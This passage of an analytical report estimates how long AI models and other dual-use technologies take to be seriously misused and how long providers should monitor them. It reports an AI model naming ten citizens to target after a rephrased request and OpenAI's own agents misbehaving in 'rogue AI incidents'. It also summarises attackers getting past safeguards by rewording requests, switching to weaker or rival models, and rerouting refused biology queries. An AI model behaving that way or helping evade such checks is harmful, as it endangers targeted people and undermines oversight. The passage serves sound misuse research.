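| Chinese campaign against Vietnam | 9 months |
| British seller of ransomware written with Claude | Some months, from January 2025 or earlier |
| French fake news network | At least 11 weeks after the first sign of coordination |
| Extortion with Claude Code | About a month |
| French-speaking activist hacking political parties | A month |
| Criminals running attacks on a stolen Claude key | About 3 weeks |

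The figure for the fake news network is an inference. Anthropic dates the first sign of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published near-identical articles within three minutes, and dates all the disruptions it describes to December or later. The table also includes only operations that somebody caught, so it omits any that are still running undetected or that ended unnoticed, and those may well be the longest.

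The Vietnam campaign lasted nine months partly because no automated check caught it. Anthropic's investigators found it through what they call ad hoc threat hunting and only afterwards built detectors for that kind of activity. Outsiders sometimes supplied the first clue. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to fake political posts in Kenya.

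The hackers worked far faster than the people looking for them. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, they took tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking developer had Claude write malware, and samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours. A provider that takes three weeks to notice such people can't stop attacks already under way, though it can prevent the next one.

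Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that gave virologists in blocked countries covert access to Claude, but its operator returned within days. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale to copy its abilities. When Alibaba lost its first pool of fake accounts, it moved its traffic to a second.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for the state intelligence service that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write dossiers on their owners without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the system because it runs on the service's own computers with local AI models.

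### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show whether misuse is becoming more common or more dangerous. To find out whether it is becoming more dangerous, Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched summaries of each user's activity against MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

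The share of users scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The median number of attack techniques per user stayed at 16, but users asked less often for help with phishing and building malware, and more often for help inside networks they had already entered. This hands-on work was associated with the highest scores. The 54 users who had AI help them move between machines inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

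Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and it could explain a lot of it. If a new detector caught twice as many medium-risk users and no more low-risk ones, the share would go from 33 to about 50 per cent even if users behaved the same way. They also found that the mix of techniques shifted towards live intrusions, which is some evidence of a real change, though a detector tuned to intrusions would produce the same pattern.

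The sample may also overrepresent people who use agents. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify them. An agent that runs hundreds of commands probably leaves a fuller record than someone who asks a chatbot three questions. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be true, but a rising share within a selected sample is not evidence for it.

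Each account's score is the sum of three parts, so an account can score high without any known victim. That is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate first, but it means that "medium risk" does not measure damage. One user can also have many accounts, and a producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29. Most importantly, the study does not give the time between each user's first malicious request and the ban, which would show whether Anthropic is getting quicker at banning such users.

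### No misuse on the newest models

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The company disrupted all the activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation.

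This is encouraging, and there is some evidence that the safeguards are partly responsible. In the exception, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

But Anthropic put the first Fable model on general sale only in June 2026, so the quiet period includes less than three months of public use. Mythos is available only to selected organisations. As with GPT-2, the quiet period is short, and for most of it fewer people could use the models. Criminals wanted access. One Russian-speaking hacker attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

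### Why old models still need watching

Zhipu's retreat is one of three cases in which people switched models because of strong safeguards on one of them. In the second, a researcher outside the United States used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, when Anthropic phased that out, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models.

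Anthropic discovered this in May 2026, a year after it released Sonnet 4. It takes the case as proof that its safeguards force such researchers onto weaker models. One case is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic does not say whether the researcher tried a stronger model first. The explanation is still plausible because the older models had looser rules. When Anthropic tested them in 2025, it judged them far from able to help a skilled user with dangerous biology.

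In the third case, the developer of the platform serving virologists modified it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. One of the platform's customers was seeking funding to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter had blocked the grant application, but the research continued.

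Judging by these cases, an old model can become more attractive to misusers as its successors get better protection. A provider that checked Sonnet 4 closely for six months after its release and then turned to newer products would have missed the bird flu work. The risk per user is lower because the older model helps less. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave this researcher mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Pushing someone from a strong model to a weak one is therefore a partial success, but pushing them to a competitor may only move the misuse to where the provider can't see it.

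Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a provider of hosted models can also end the risk from an old model by withdrawing it, though the researcher then moved to the next-weakest model on offer.

None of this gives a date for the first misuse, serious or minor. The scientists clearly evaded Anthropic's controls on who may use its models, but Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and studying how a virus changes can help people recognise a dangerous natural strain. Under the working rule, the biology cases count as possible preparation at most.

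### Thirty days of research

Preparation for harmful use is hard to tell from science. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm.

Anthropic gives no number for "some". Suppose, for illustration, that it was five. A provider that treated all 35 as threats would be wrong about 30 of them, and most of the people it cut off would be scientists doing normal work. If it ignored all 35, it would miss the five. The search did not show which of the worrying efforts, if any, had a military purpose.

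Reading research closely does not always show whether it is meant to cause harm. One customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and Anthropic's filters did not block it. The project aimed to find genes whose removal weakens a virus, but the same findings could help someone keep a virus dangerous. The Soviet weapons programme relied on the same ambiguity.

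The search probably also missed people, because it could include only users whom Anthropic had linked to a state institution. The customer with the grant application had come through a reseller, whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated people and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Some traffic from other resellers went through services that kept no record of its content.

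Even so, a provider can now see the kind of work that Soviet laboratories hid from Western governments. Anthropic reports that one researcher, working on toxins for a national programme, told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, an instruction that was itself a clue. When scientists on a secret programme use a foreign company's AI, the programme may surface years earlier than the Soviet programme did, if somebody at the company looks and recognises what they find.

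### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since its joint announcement with Microsoft in February 2024. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks. It concluded that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities from its models.

Google reported a more abrupt change over the same period. Sandra Joyce, who heads its threat intelligence group, wrote that until the group's January 2025 report, attackers had used Google's Gemini models mostly for productivity gains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, found that within the past year they had started to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use. By November 2026, the group was describing a move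 from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) cites a case from the September edition in which a criminal group used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic also found that none of the hacking operations in its latest report depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software, and AI let one person do the work of a team. OpenAI made its judgement in October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, and the agents have improved since. The clearest evidence that attackers were making serious use of agents in 2025 comes from Anthropic alone, and Google's account of the move to autonomous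 agents dates from 2026.

The companies' figures cannot be combined into a rate. OpenAI counts networks and Guru and colleagues count accounts, so the man in Bangladesh would be one case in the first total and could be 29 in the second. Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic says that it usually loses sight of an influence operation once the material leaves Claude. A Chinese studio that defrauded users of its dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. It used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make the pictures. Google also gets information from Mandiant, its security firm, which investigates break-ins for the victims.

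### Only the providers have the records

All these findings rest on logs that only the providers hold, and the providers decide what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents to avoid exposing scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't check whether Anthropic judged the research fairly. None of the companies publishes a complete list of the operations it has found, with their start and end dates.

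A company may prefer to hide embarrassing failures, but it may also like to publicise dramatic catches that make its model look powerful and its safeguards effective. In its report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its products and argues for the kind of restricted access to biology tools that it already favours. It also admits to embarrassing failures. In one case, Claude refused to help Chinese officials with a report on suppressing unrest, then named ten citizens to target when the user rephrased the request. In another, it helped a state security office through many sessions without objecting.

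Outsiders have confirmed that a few of these operations existed. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had exposed a surveillance company's product in 2023, three years before Anthropic caught someone apparently building it with Claude. These outside reports don't show how many other operations the providers missed, or found and did not mention.

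## The lags compared

Twenty of the products and methods in the case histories have release dates firm enough to compare. For fifteen of them, the first serious misuse can also be dated, at least roughly. The other five are censored, so their onset lag is the time from release to December 2026. The dates come from separate histories with different standards of evidence.

| Technology | Release | First serious misuse | Recognition | First response | Onset lag | Detection lag | Response lag |
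|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | Dec 1875 | Dec 1875 | Apr 1883 | 8 years | Days | 7 years |
| Ammonium nitrate and fuel oil | About 1955 | Aug 1970 | Aug 1970 | Dec 2007 | 15 years | Days | 37 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Nov 1973 | Censored | – | – | 53 years so far | – | – |
| Made-to-order DNA | By 2002 | Censored | – | – | 24 years so far | – | – |
| MySpace (harassment) | About 2003 | Oct 2006 | Not dated | Not dated | 3 years | Not dated | Not dated |
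| Metasploit | 2003 | By Nov 2008 | Not dated | Not dated | At most 5 years | Not dated | Not dated |
| Facebook (incitement) | Feb 2004 | July 2014 | Nov 2013 or Aug 2018 | Aug 2018 | 10 years | None or 4 years | Almost 5 years or none |
| Twitter (directed attacks) | 2006 | Jan 2016 | 2014 | Mid-2015 | Almost 10 years | None | About a year |
| Facebook's developer interface | 2010 | Summer 2014 | Dec 2015 | Dec 2015 | 4 years | 18 months | Days |
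| Mimikatz | 2011 | June 2011 | July 2011 | Oct 2013 | Weeks | 1 month | 2 years |
| CRISPR | June 2012 | Censored | – | – | 14 years so far | – | – |
| DJI Phantom drone | Jan 2013 | Oct 2016 | Oct 2016 | Dec 2016 to Apr 2017 | 3 years 9 months | Days | 2 to 6 months |
| Face-swapping | By Jan 2018 | During 2018 | Dec 2017 | Jan 2018 | Under a year | None | 7 weeks |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | Censored | – | – | Almost 8 years so far | – | – |
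| DeepNude | June 2019 | By July 2020 | Oct 2020 | June 2019 | At most 13 months | At least 3 months | None |
| Stable Diffusion | Aug 2022 | By Sept 2023 | Sept 2023 | Nov 2022 | At most 13 months | Not dated | None |
| ElevenLabs | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024, if deceived voters count | Jan 2024 | Feb 2023 | 1 year | Days | None |
| Claude Code | Feb 2025 | July 2025 | About Aug 2025 | About Aug 2025 | 5 months | 1 month | Not dated |
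| Sora 2 | Sept 2025 | Censored | – | – | 14 months so far | – | – |
| Grok photo editing | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Days | Days | Days |

"None" means people already knew of the misuse, or had already acted against it, before it became serious. ChatGPT and Hidden Tear are missing because nobody can say with confidence when their first serious misuse happened. Mirai and EternalBlue are missing because they were weapons from the start. The Facebook and Twitter rows each cover only one kind of misuse. Swindlers and bullies must have seriously harmed people on both platforms earlier, as a bully did on MySpace.

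### Medians

The known onset lags range from a few days for Grok to fifteen years for ammonium nitrate, with a median of three years. That median excludes the five censored cases. Four of them can be added without knowing their final lags, because those lags already exceed any plausible median and so belong in the upper half. Sora 2 is too recent to place in either half, so the medians for all twenty cases are approximate.

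| Way of counting | Median of known onset lags | Median with censored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dates as in the table above | 3 years | About 4 years |
| Earliest defensible release dates | 4 years | About 5 years |
| Latest defensible release dates | 13 months | About 3 years |
| Any known misuse, however minor | 10 months | About 2 years |

With the earliest dates, the lag for drones starts with the model planes of the mid-twentieth century, and the lag for Mimikatz starts with its 2007 version. With the latest dates, the lag for Facebook starts with the opening of Myanmar's phone market, the lag for online attack planning with the launch of Telegram, and the lag for Claude Code with its general release. The last row includes cases such as the Soviet weapons work and the edited babies.

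AI models also complicate release dates because a capability can come out twice, first on a company's servers and later in a model that anyone can download. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find and exploit software flaws, reports that open-weight models match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. If that gap applied to Claude Code, the extortion campaign of July 2025 came before an open equivalent existed, so an onset lag counted from that equivalent's release would be negative.

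Detection lags are much shorter. The twelve that can be dated run from a few hours to eighteen months, or four years if Facebook recognised the danger in Myanmar only when its leaders admitted it. The median is a matter of days, though it covers only misuses that somebody found. Changing the release date does not affect these lags, since they are measured from the misuse. Counting minor misuses raises the median to a few weeks and the longest lag to almost fifteen years, for the Soviet programme.

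Response lags vary the most, from days to 37 years. Companies that ran the service could act in days, while laws usually took years. In five of the fifteen cases, somebody acted before the first serious misuse but did not prevent it. Stable Diffusion was one of these. According to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Representative Anna Eshoo called for an investigation of its misuse one month after its release, a year before the flood of abuse images counted here as its first serious misuse.

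### What separates short lags from long ones

Much of the difference in onset lags reflects what a person needs besides the released technology. The image tools in the table require almost nothing else, and people used all of them to seriously harm others within about a year. Building a virus from ordered DNA takes a laboratory, practice and patience, and 24 years have passed without a known attack. GPT-2 does not fit this pattern, since it was easy to run but has no known serious misuse. Ease of use probably matters only when the new tool is better than what criminals already have.

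The number of users matters too. In Myanmar, the deadly riots linked to Facebook came only after cheap phones had put many people online. In *Jihadist terrorists as early adopters*, Torres-Soriano (2026) found the same pattern among everyone arrested in Spain for jihadist activity online between 2001 and 2024. They mostly took up Facebook, YouTube and Twitter when the general public did, but adopted Telegram relatively early because it was more secure. Arrest records probably understate such exceptions, since people who chose secure tools early were harder to catch. Mimikatz, a specialist's program, is a clearer exception. It had few users, but an intruder misused it within weeks, since a small group is enough if many of its members break into computers.

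Detection depends partly on whether the harm can be seen. Bombs and bomb-dropping drones were obvious at once, but the people whose profiles went to Cambridge Analytica had no way of noticing. Even visible harm is not always recognisable as an attack. Health officials in Oregon took a year to learn that the Rajneesh salad-bar poisonings were deliberate.

Secrecy lengthened detection by years in the Soviet case. It did little for Alexander Keith, whose bomb went off in front of a crowd.

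Who holds the evidence also affects how quickly harmful use surfaces. A company that has the records can detect it quickly, but only if someone looks at them. Anthropic stopped the Claude Code extortionist after about a month, probably because every command passed through its servers. Facebook had the records of what Aleksandr Kogan's app collected, but took eighteen months to learn where the data had gone. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Those incidents were not misuse, since OpenAI's own agents misbehaved, but OpenAI held the evidence there too.

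These factors overlap too much for fifteen cases to separate them. The image generators took little skill to use, had many users and did visible harm, so their short lags fit any of the three explanations.

### From years to days

The lags seem much shorter for newer products. Among products with known lags, the median is eight years for the seven released before 2011 and just under one year for the six released from 2018 onwards. Part of that drop would appear even if harmful uses were surfacing no faster than before.

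Suppose five technologies are released at the start of 2003, five more in 2013 and five more in 2023. In each group, the five technologies are first seriously misused after 1, 2, 6, 10 and 15 years. Someone collects the known cases at the end of 2026.

| Release | Lags visible by the end of 2026 | Median of visible lags | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1, 2, 6, 10 and 15 years | 6 years | 6 years |
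| 2013 | 1, 2, 6 and 10 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 2023 | 1 and 2 years | 1½ years | 6 years |

No one can observe a ten-year lag for a technology released in 2023 until 2033. The collector would therefore conclude that misuse comes four times faster than it used to, although the three groups are identical.

Statisticians call this right truncation, and epidemiologists encounter it at the start of every outbreak. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient who fell ill on 20 March would be in that group only if they died within 16 days, and one who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting for right truncation raised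 the estimated average time from infection to symptoms in early Wuhan data from 3.49 days to 4.69.

Seaman and colleagues point out that the correction cannot show what share of cases have delays longer than the whole period of observation. Data on AI products from the past four years therefore cannot show how many of them will first be seriously misused in their tenth year. A related bias arises when cases are multiplying, because most cases are then recent and the visible delays are mostly short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists this bias alongside censoring and truncation.

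Comparing products over only their first thirteen months avoids truncation. None of the nine products in the table released before 2011 is known to have been seriously misused in that time. Of the seven released from 2018 onwards that are at least thirteen months old, five were. The groups do differ, but the period may not be the reason. Four of the five make fake pictures or voices, which people can misuse without any preparation, and no product of that kind existed in 1955. Better records in recent years probably also shorten the recent lags.

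Computer security has the best figures on speed, but the trend depends on the measure. Mandiant's average time from patch to attack has fallen below zero, meaning that attacks now come before the patch on average. But *SoK* also cites VulnCheck, another security firm, which finds that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat.

Medicine has far more data on lags, though for side effects rather than misuse. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of eight years between a drug's launch and the first report of harm, and four years for drugs launched after 1960. They attribute the drop to better monitoring, which must be partly right. But a drug launched in 2005 could enter their collection only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so this cutoff must also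 explain some of the drop. For drugs launched after 1960, the time from the first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently.

### The cases that are missing

The table includes only technologies whose misuse became famous or was widely feared. Recombinant DNA, CRISPR and GPT-2 have no known serious misuse, but all three caused public alarm. The table omits technologies that nobody feared or abused, so it cannot show what share of dual-use technologies are ever misused.

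*How safe are new drugs?* examined 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, of which only 22 were later withdrawn. A median calculated from the withdrawn drugs therefore describes only about one drug in 24. The share of dual-use technologies that people eventually misuse seriously is unknown.

Hidden misuse distorts the figures in the other direction. If an earlier crime went unnoticed, the true onset lag is shorter than the table shows and the detection lag is longer, perhaps by years. Several of the recorded dates are only when somebody looked for misuse. Stable Diffusion's first serious misuse appears under September 2023 because the Internet Watch Foundation counted abuse images that month.

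The cases are also few, and some are closely related. Facebook appears twice, and five of the fifteen known lags belong to tools for faking people. Adding one more product with a lag of under a year would lower the median known lag from three years to about two, and adding a second would lower it to thirteen months. The three-year figure is best quoted with this caveat.

### The delay inside incident databases

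Public databases of AI incidents add a delay of their own. The AI Incident Database builds its entries from news reports, so an event has to reach a journalist and then an editor. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured the delay between event and report. The delay averaged 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, and the median for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the gap here, because a few very late reports can pull up an average. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving car delays implies a median of only about 17 days.

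Before fitting their curves, they discarded records with a negative delay or one longer than five years, typically 8 to 13 per cent of the total. That is reasonable for correcting recent counts, since many such records are probably errors, but it also excludes the harms that took longest to surface.

Editors add old events in batches. Atherton lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, including one about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Another is about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the attacker allegedly planned with help from ChatGPT. That entry appeared more than a year after the shooting. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT's onset lag is at most two and a half years. The same batch contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton decided to search the local press there.

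A database can also miss the start of a problem. Abraham and colleagues found almost no deepfake incidents before 2023 and describe the period up to March 2022 as dormant, but the Telegram nudification bot had passed the threshold for serious misuse by July 2020 at the latest. Dating serious misuse by the rise in database entries would therefore put it at least a year and a half too late.

California allows a rare check on the database, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. The state recorded at least one collision in every month that Abraham and colleagues compared, while the database had no incident in more than half of those months. Many of the collisions were presumably too minor for the news. Even so, the two series were barely correlated (0.12), so a month with few incidents in the database was poor evidence that few collisions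 had happened.

Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that relying on journalism favours attention-grabbing cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rise in incident counts can mean more reporting, more people using AI or more harm per use, and the raw number does not show which.

### What a proper dataset would need

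The most important step is to list the technologies before knowing what became of them. Drug researchers can do this because regulators keep a register of approvals. Fricker, writing for the cancer news service ecancer, describes a study that followed all 222 new drugs the American regulator approved between 2001 and 2010, with follow-up ending in February 2017. The median time to the first safety problem was 4.2 years, and 30.8 per cent of the drugs had one within ten years. Because the list included drugs that had no safety problems, the study could estimate how often problems appear as well as how soon.

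Nobody keeps a register of dual-use technologies, but a researcher could list every product that a trade magazine reviewed in a given year, or every model on a sharing site on a given day. The list also has to be old enough for late harms to have appeared. For this reason, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, used research from 1990 to 2010. It cites a finding that only half of the most serious new drug warnings came within seven years of launch. An old list of technologies would show long lags but might not tell us much about AI, and somebody would have to follow a list of this year's AI models for a decade or more to find any long lags.

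Before the search begins, researchers must also set rules for what counts as release, how much harm is serious, and who has to know about a misuse before it counts as recognised. Onakpoya and colleagues had one person extract the dates and another verify them, which would work here too. Some cases will be unclear under any rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. For unclear cases, giving the earliest and latest possible dates would be more honest than a single guess.

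Each date needs a dated source, so that later readers can see when the misuse became known as well as when it happened. Censored cases need a record of where and when somebody searched, because an empty row could otherwise mean that nobody looked. Yearly user counts would help to separate dangerous products from popular ones.

It would also help to know how long attackers would have taken to find a substitute if the product had never come out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models decisions about releasing open-weight AI. The model depends on that figure for skilled attackers, and the paper lists it among six quantities that nobody has measured.

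## How long an AI model needs to be monitored

A monitoring period has to be long enough for the first serious misuse to happen and for somebody to notice it. The median onset lag in the case histories was about three years. Turning that lag into a monitoring period requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that if nobody has seriously misused a model yet, the chance that somebody does so next month is the same whether the model is one month old or fifty. If the yearly rate is r, the chance that the first serious misuse comes within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Half of first misuses happen by the median lag, so r is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median lag in years.

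If the median time to first misuse is three years, r is 0.231, and one year of monitoring catches 1 − e^(−0.231), or about 21 per cent, of first misuses. Five years of monitoring catches about 69 per cent. If the median is three months, r is 2.77, and one year catches about 94 per cent.

| Median onset lag | Caught in 6 months | Caught in 1 year | Caught in 5 years | Time to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
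| 3 months | 75% | 94% | Almost 100% | 10 months |
| 1 year | 29% | 50% | 97% | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 years | 11% | 21% | 69% | 10 years |
| 8 years | 4% | 8% | 35% | 27 years |

Catching nine in ten first misuses takes about 3.3 times the median time to first misuse, whatever that median is. The length of monitoring therefore depends almost entirely on which median is used, and the right one is unclear from the record. The median was eight years for products released before 2011, but the first misuse took five months for Claude Code and days for Grok's photo editing.

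Misuse also takes time to detect. If noticing a misuse takes d years, watching for t years reveals only the misuses that begin in the first t − d years, and the chance of catching the first one falls to 1 − e^(−r(t − d)). If the median time to the first misuse is three months, a detection lag of one month, about what Anthropic needed to stop the Claude Code extortionist, lowers the chance of catching it within a year only from 94 to 92 per cent. A lag of nine months, as long as Chinese hackers used Claude against Vietnam, would lower it to 50 per cent. If the median is three years, a lag of eighteen months, as in the Cambridge Analytica case, lowers the chance of catching the first misuse within five years from 69 to 55 per cent. A provider that keeps its logs can find some of the misuses it missed by searching them later.

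### What silence proves

People can learn from a year without serious misuse only because they don't know the exact hazard rate. Each such year makes high rates less likely. If they knew the rate was a constant 0.231 a year, the chance of a first serious misuse in the next twelve months would be 21 per cent on the day of release and still 21 per cent after ten years without one.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If no events have occurred in n user-years (one user-year is one person using the model for a year), the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the rate per user-year is p, the chance of no events in n user-years is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches 3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event would be more than 95 per cent.

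Suppose a provider monitors 200 million users for six months, or 100 million user-years, and finds no serious misuse. The upper bound on the rate is then three per 100 million user-years, which would allow up to 30 serious misuses a year among a billion users.

If the number of users stays constant, the upper bound on serious misuses per year depends only on how long the model has gone without one. After one year, the bound is three a year, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Anthropic's finding of almost no misuse of its Fable models covered less than three months of public use. Three divided by a quarter of a year is twelve, so that record is compatible with twelve serious misuses a year even if the number of users never grows.

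The rule also requires that monitoring catch every misuse. If it catches one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, so 30 a year becomes 300. The rule also treats all users as alike, but data on a million office workers drafting emails reveals little about what an extortionist would do. It would be better to count only the years of use by people with bad intentions, but nobody knows that number.

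A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in, and it gives a forecast instead of a bound. After t quiet years, the chance of s more quiet years is (b + t)/(b + t + s). The formula comes from giving the unknown rate an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b, which makes low rates likelier than high ones, and averaging the chance of quiet years over all possible rates. The assumption is the value of b, the median onset lag, in years, that one would have guessed before release.

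| Quiet years so far | Next year quiet if b is 3 months | If b is 3 years | If b is 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 89% |
| 1 | 56% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The forecast for an AI model in its first year depends mostly on the prior guess, which has little effect after ten quiet years. Even after five quiet years, with b at three years, the chance of five more quiet years is only 8/13, or 62 per cent.

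A model needs to be monitored for longer when the rate of serious misuse is uncertain. Before any evidence comes in, the chance that the first serious misuse happens within t years is t/(b + t), where b is the median wait in years. If b is three, the chance takes 27 years to reach 90 per cent, compared with ten years when the rate is known, because some of the possible rates are very low.

### When the risk changes after release

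Both calculations treat a model's risk as fixed on the day of release, but what a model can do depends partly on how much computing its user buys. The Decoder describes tests by Lyptus Research that measured how long a hacking task models could handle, based on the time it would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when allowed to process two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million.

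Prices fall as well, so more people can afford the larger budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect, in which a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so people with smaller budgets can reach it.

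New techniques can raise the risk suddenly, and changes in safeguards can raise or lower it. A provider can add a filter to a hosted model overnight, but users find ways around filters. For open-weight models, Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards that developers trained in.

Changes in the hazard rate have a large effect on how long harmful uses take to surface. Suppose three models start with the same hazard rate, which would give a median of three years if it stayed constant. The rate then halves every year for the first model, stays constant for the second and doubles every year for the third.

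| Hazard rate | First serious misuse within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 15% | 28% |
| Stays constant | 21% | 69% |
| Doubles every year | 28% | Almost 100% |

After one year, each of the three models has probably had no incidents. Four years later, somebody has almost certainly misused the third, while the first will probably never be seriously misused. Since a first year without incidents doesn't distinguish the models, a provider needs to track what drives the rate of misuse, such as prices, tools and known ways around the safeguards, as well as counting incidents.

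It also makes sense to restart the monitoring period whenever a change makes it much easier to cause harm. For example, Grok's record before X added photo editing was a poor guide to how fast abuse would spread afterwards.

Restarting the monitoring period after a major change need not discard everything learned before. With b at three years and two quiet years completed, the chance that the next year will also be quiet is 83 per cent (5/6). A full restart returns it to 75 per cent, but if half of the earlier experience still applies, it is 80 per cent. Deciding which changes are major is harder, because providers constantly adjust hosted models and a company that wants to stop monitoring has a reason to call every change minor.

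### Watching the capability

Providers usually retire a hosted version of a model within a year or two. If the median time to first serious misuse is three years, only 37 per cent of first serious misuses would happen within two years, so most would come after the version had been retired. Its successor can normally do everything it could, and more. Providers therefore can't monitor one version for ten years, but they can monitor an ability, such as breaking into company networks without human help, for that long if they carry the records over from each version to the next. For example, the fake news that OpenAI watched for with GPT-2 came years later, from another company's model.

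Monitoring an ability requires knowing when models acquire it, but tests detect this late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this delay with nearly the same mathematics as the onset lag, but use the level of danger in place of time. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level any test has demonstrated, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k and a model has passed a threshold by x, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−kx).

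If evaluators notice half of crossings by the time models are one generation past the threshold, they would still be missing a quarter after two generations and an eighth after three. This is theory, and Bova and colleagues accept that the sensitivity of real tests would be difficult to measure. They recommend dividing effort between tests for abilities close to what models have now and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how far a model can go past a threshold before anyone notices.

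### What medicines suggest

Drug regulators have monitored released products for decades. The study of 222 new American drugs by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, found a median of 4.2 years to the first safety event, not far from the three-year median for misuse. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label) and 59 official safety communications over a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

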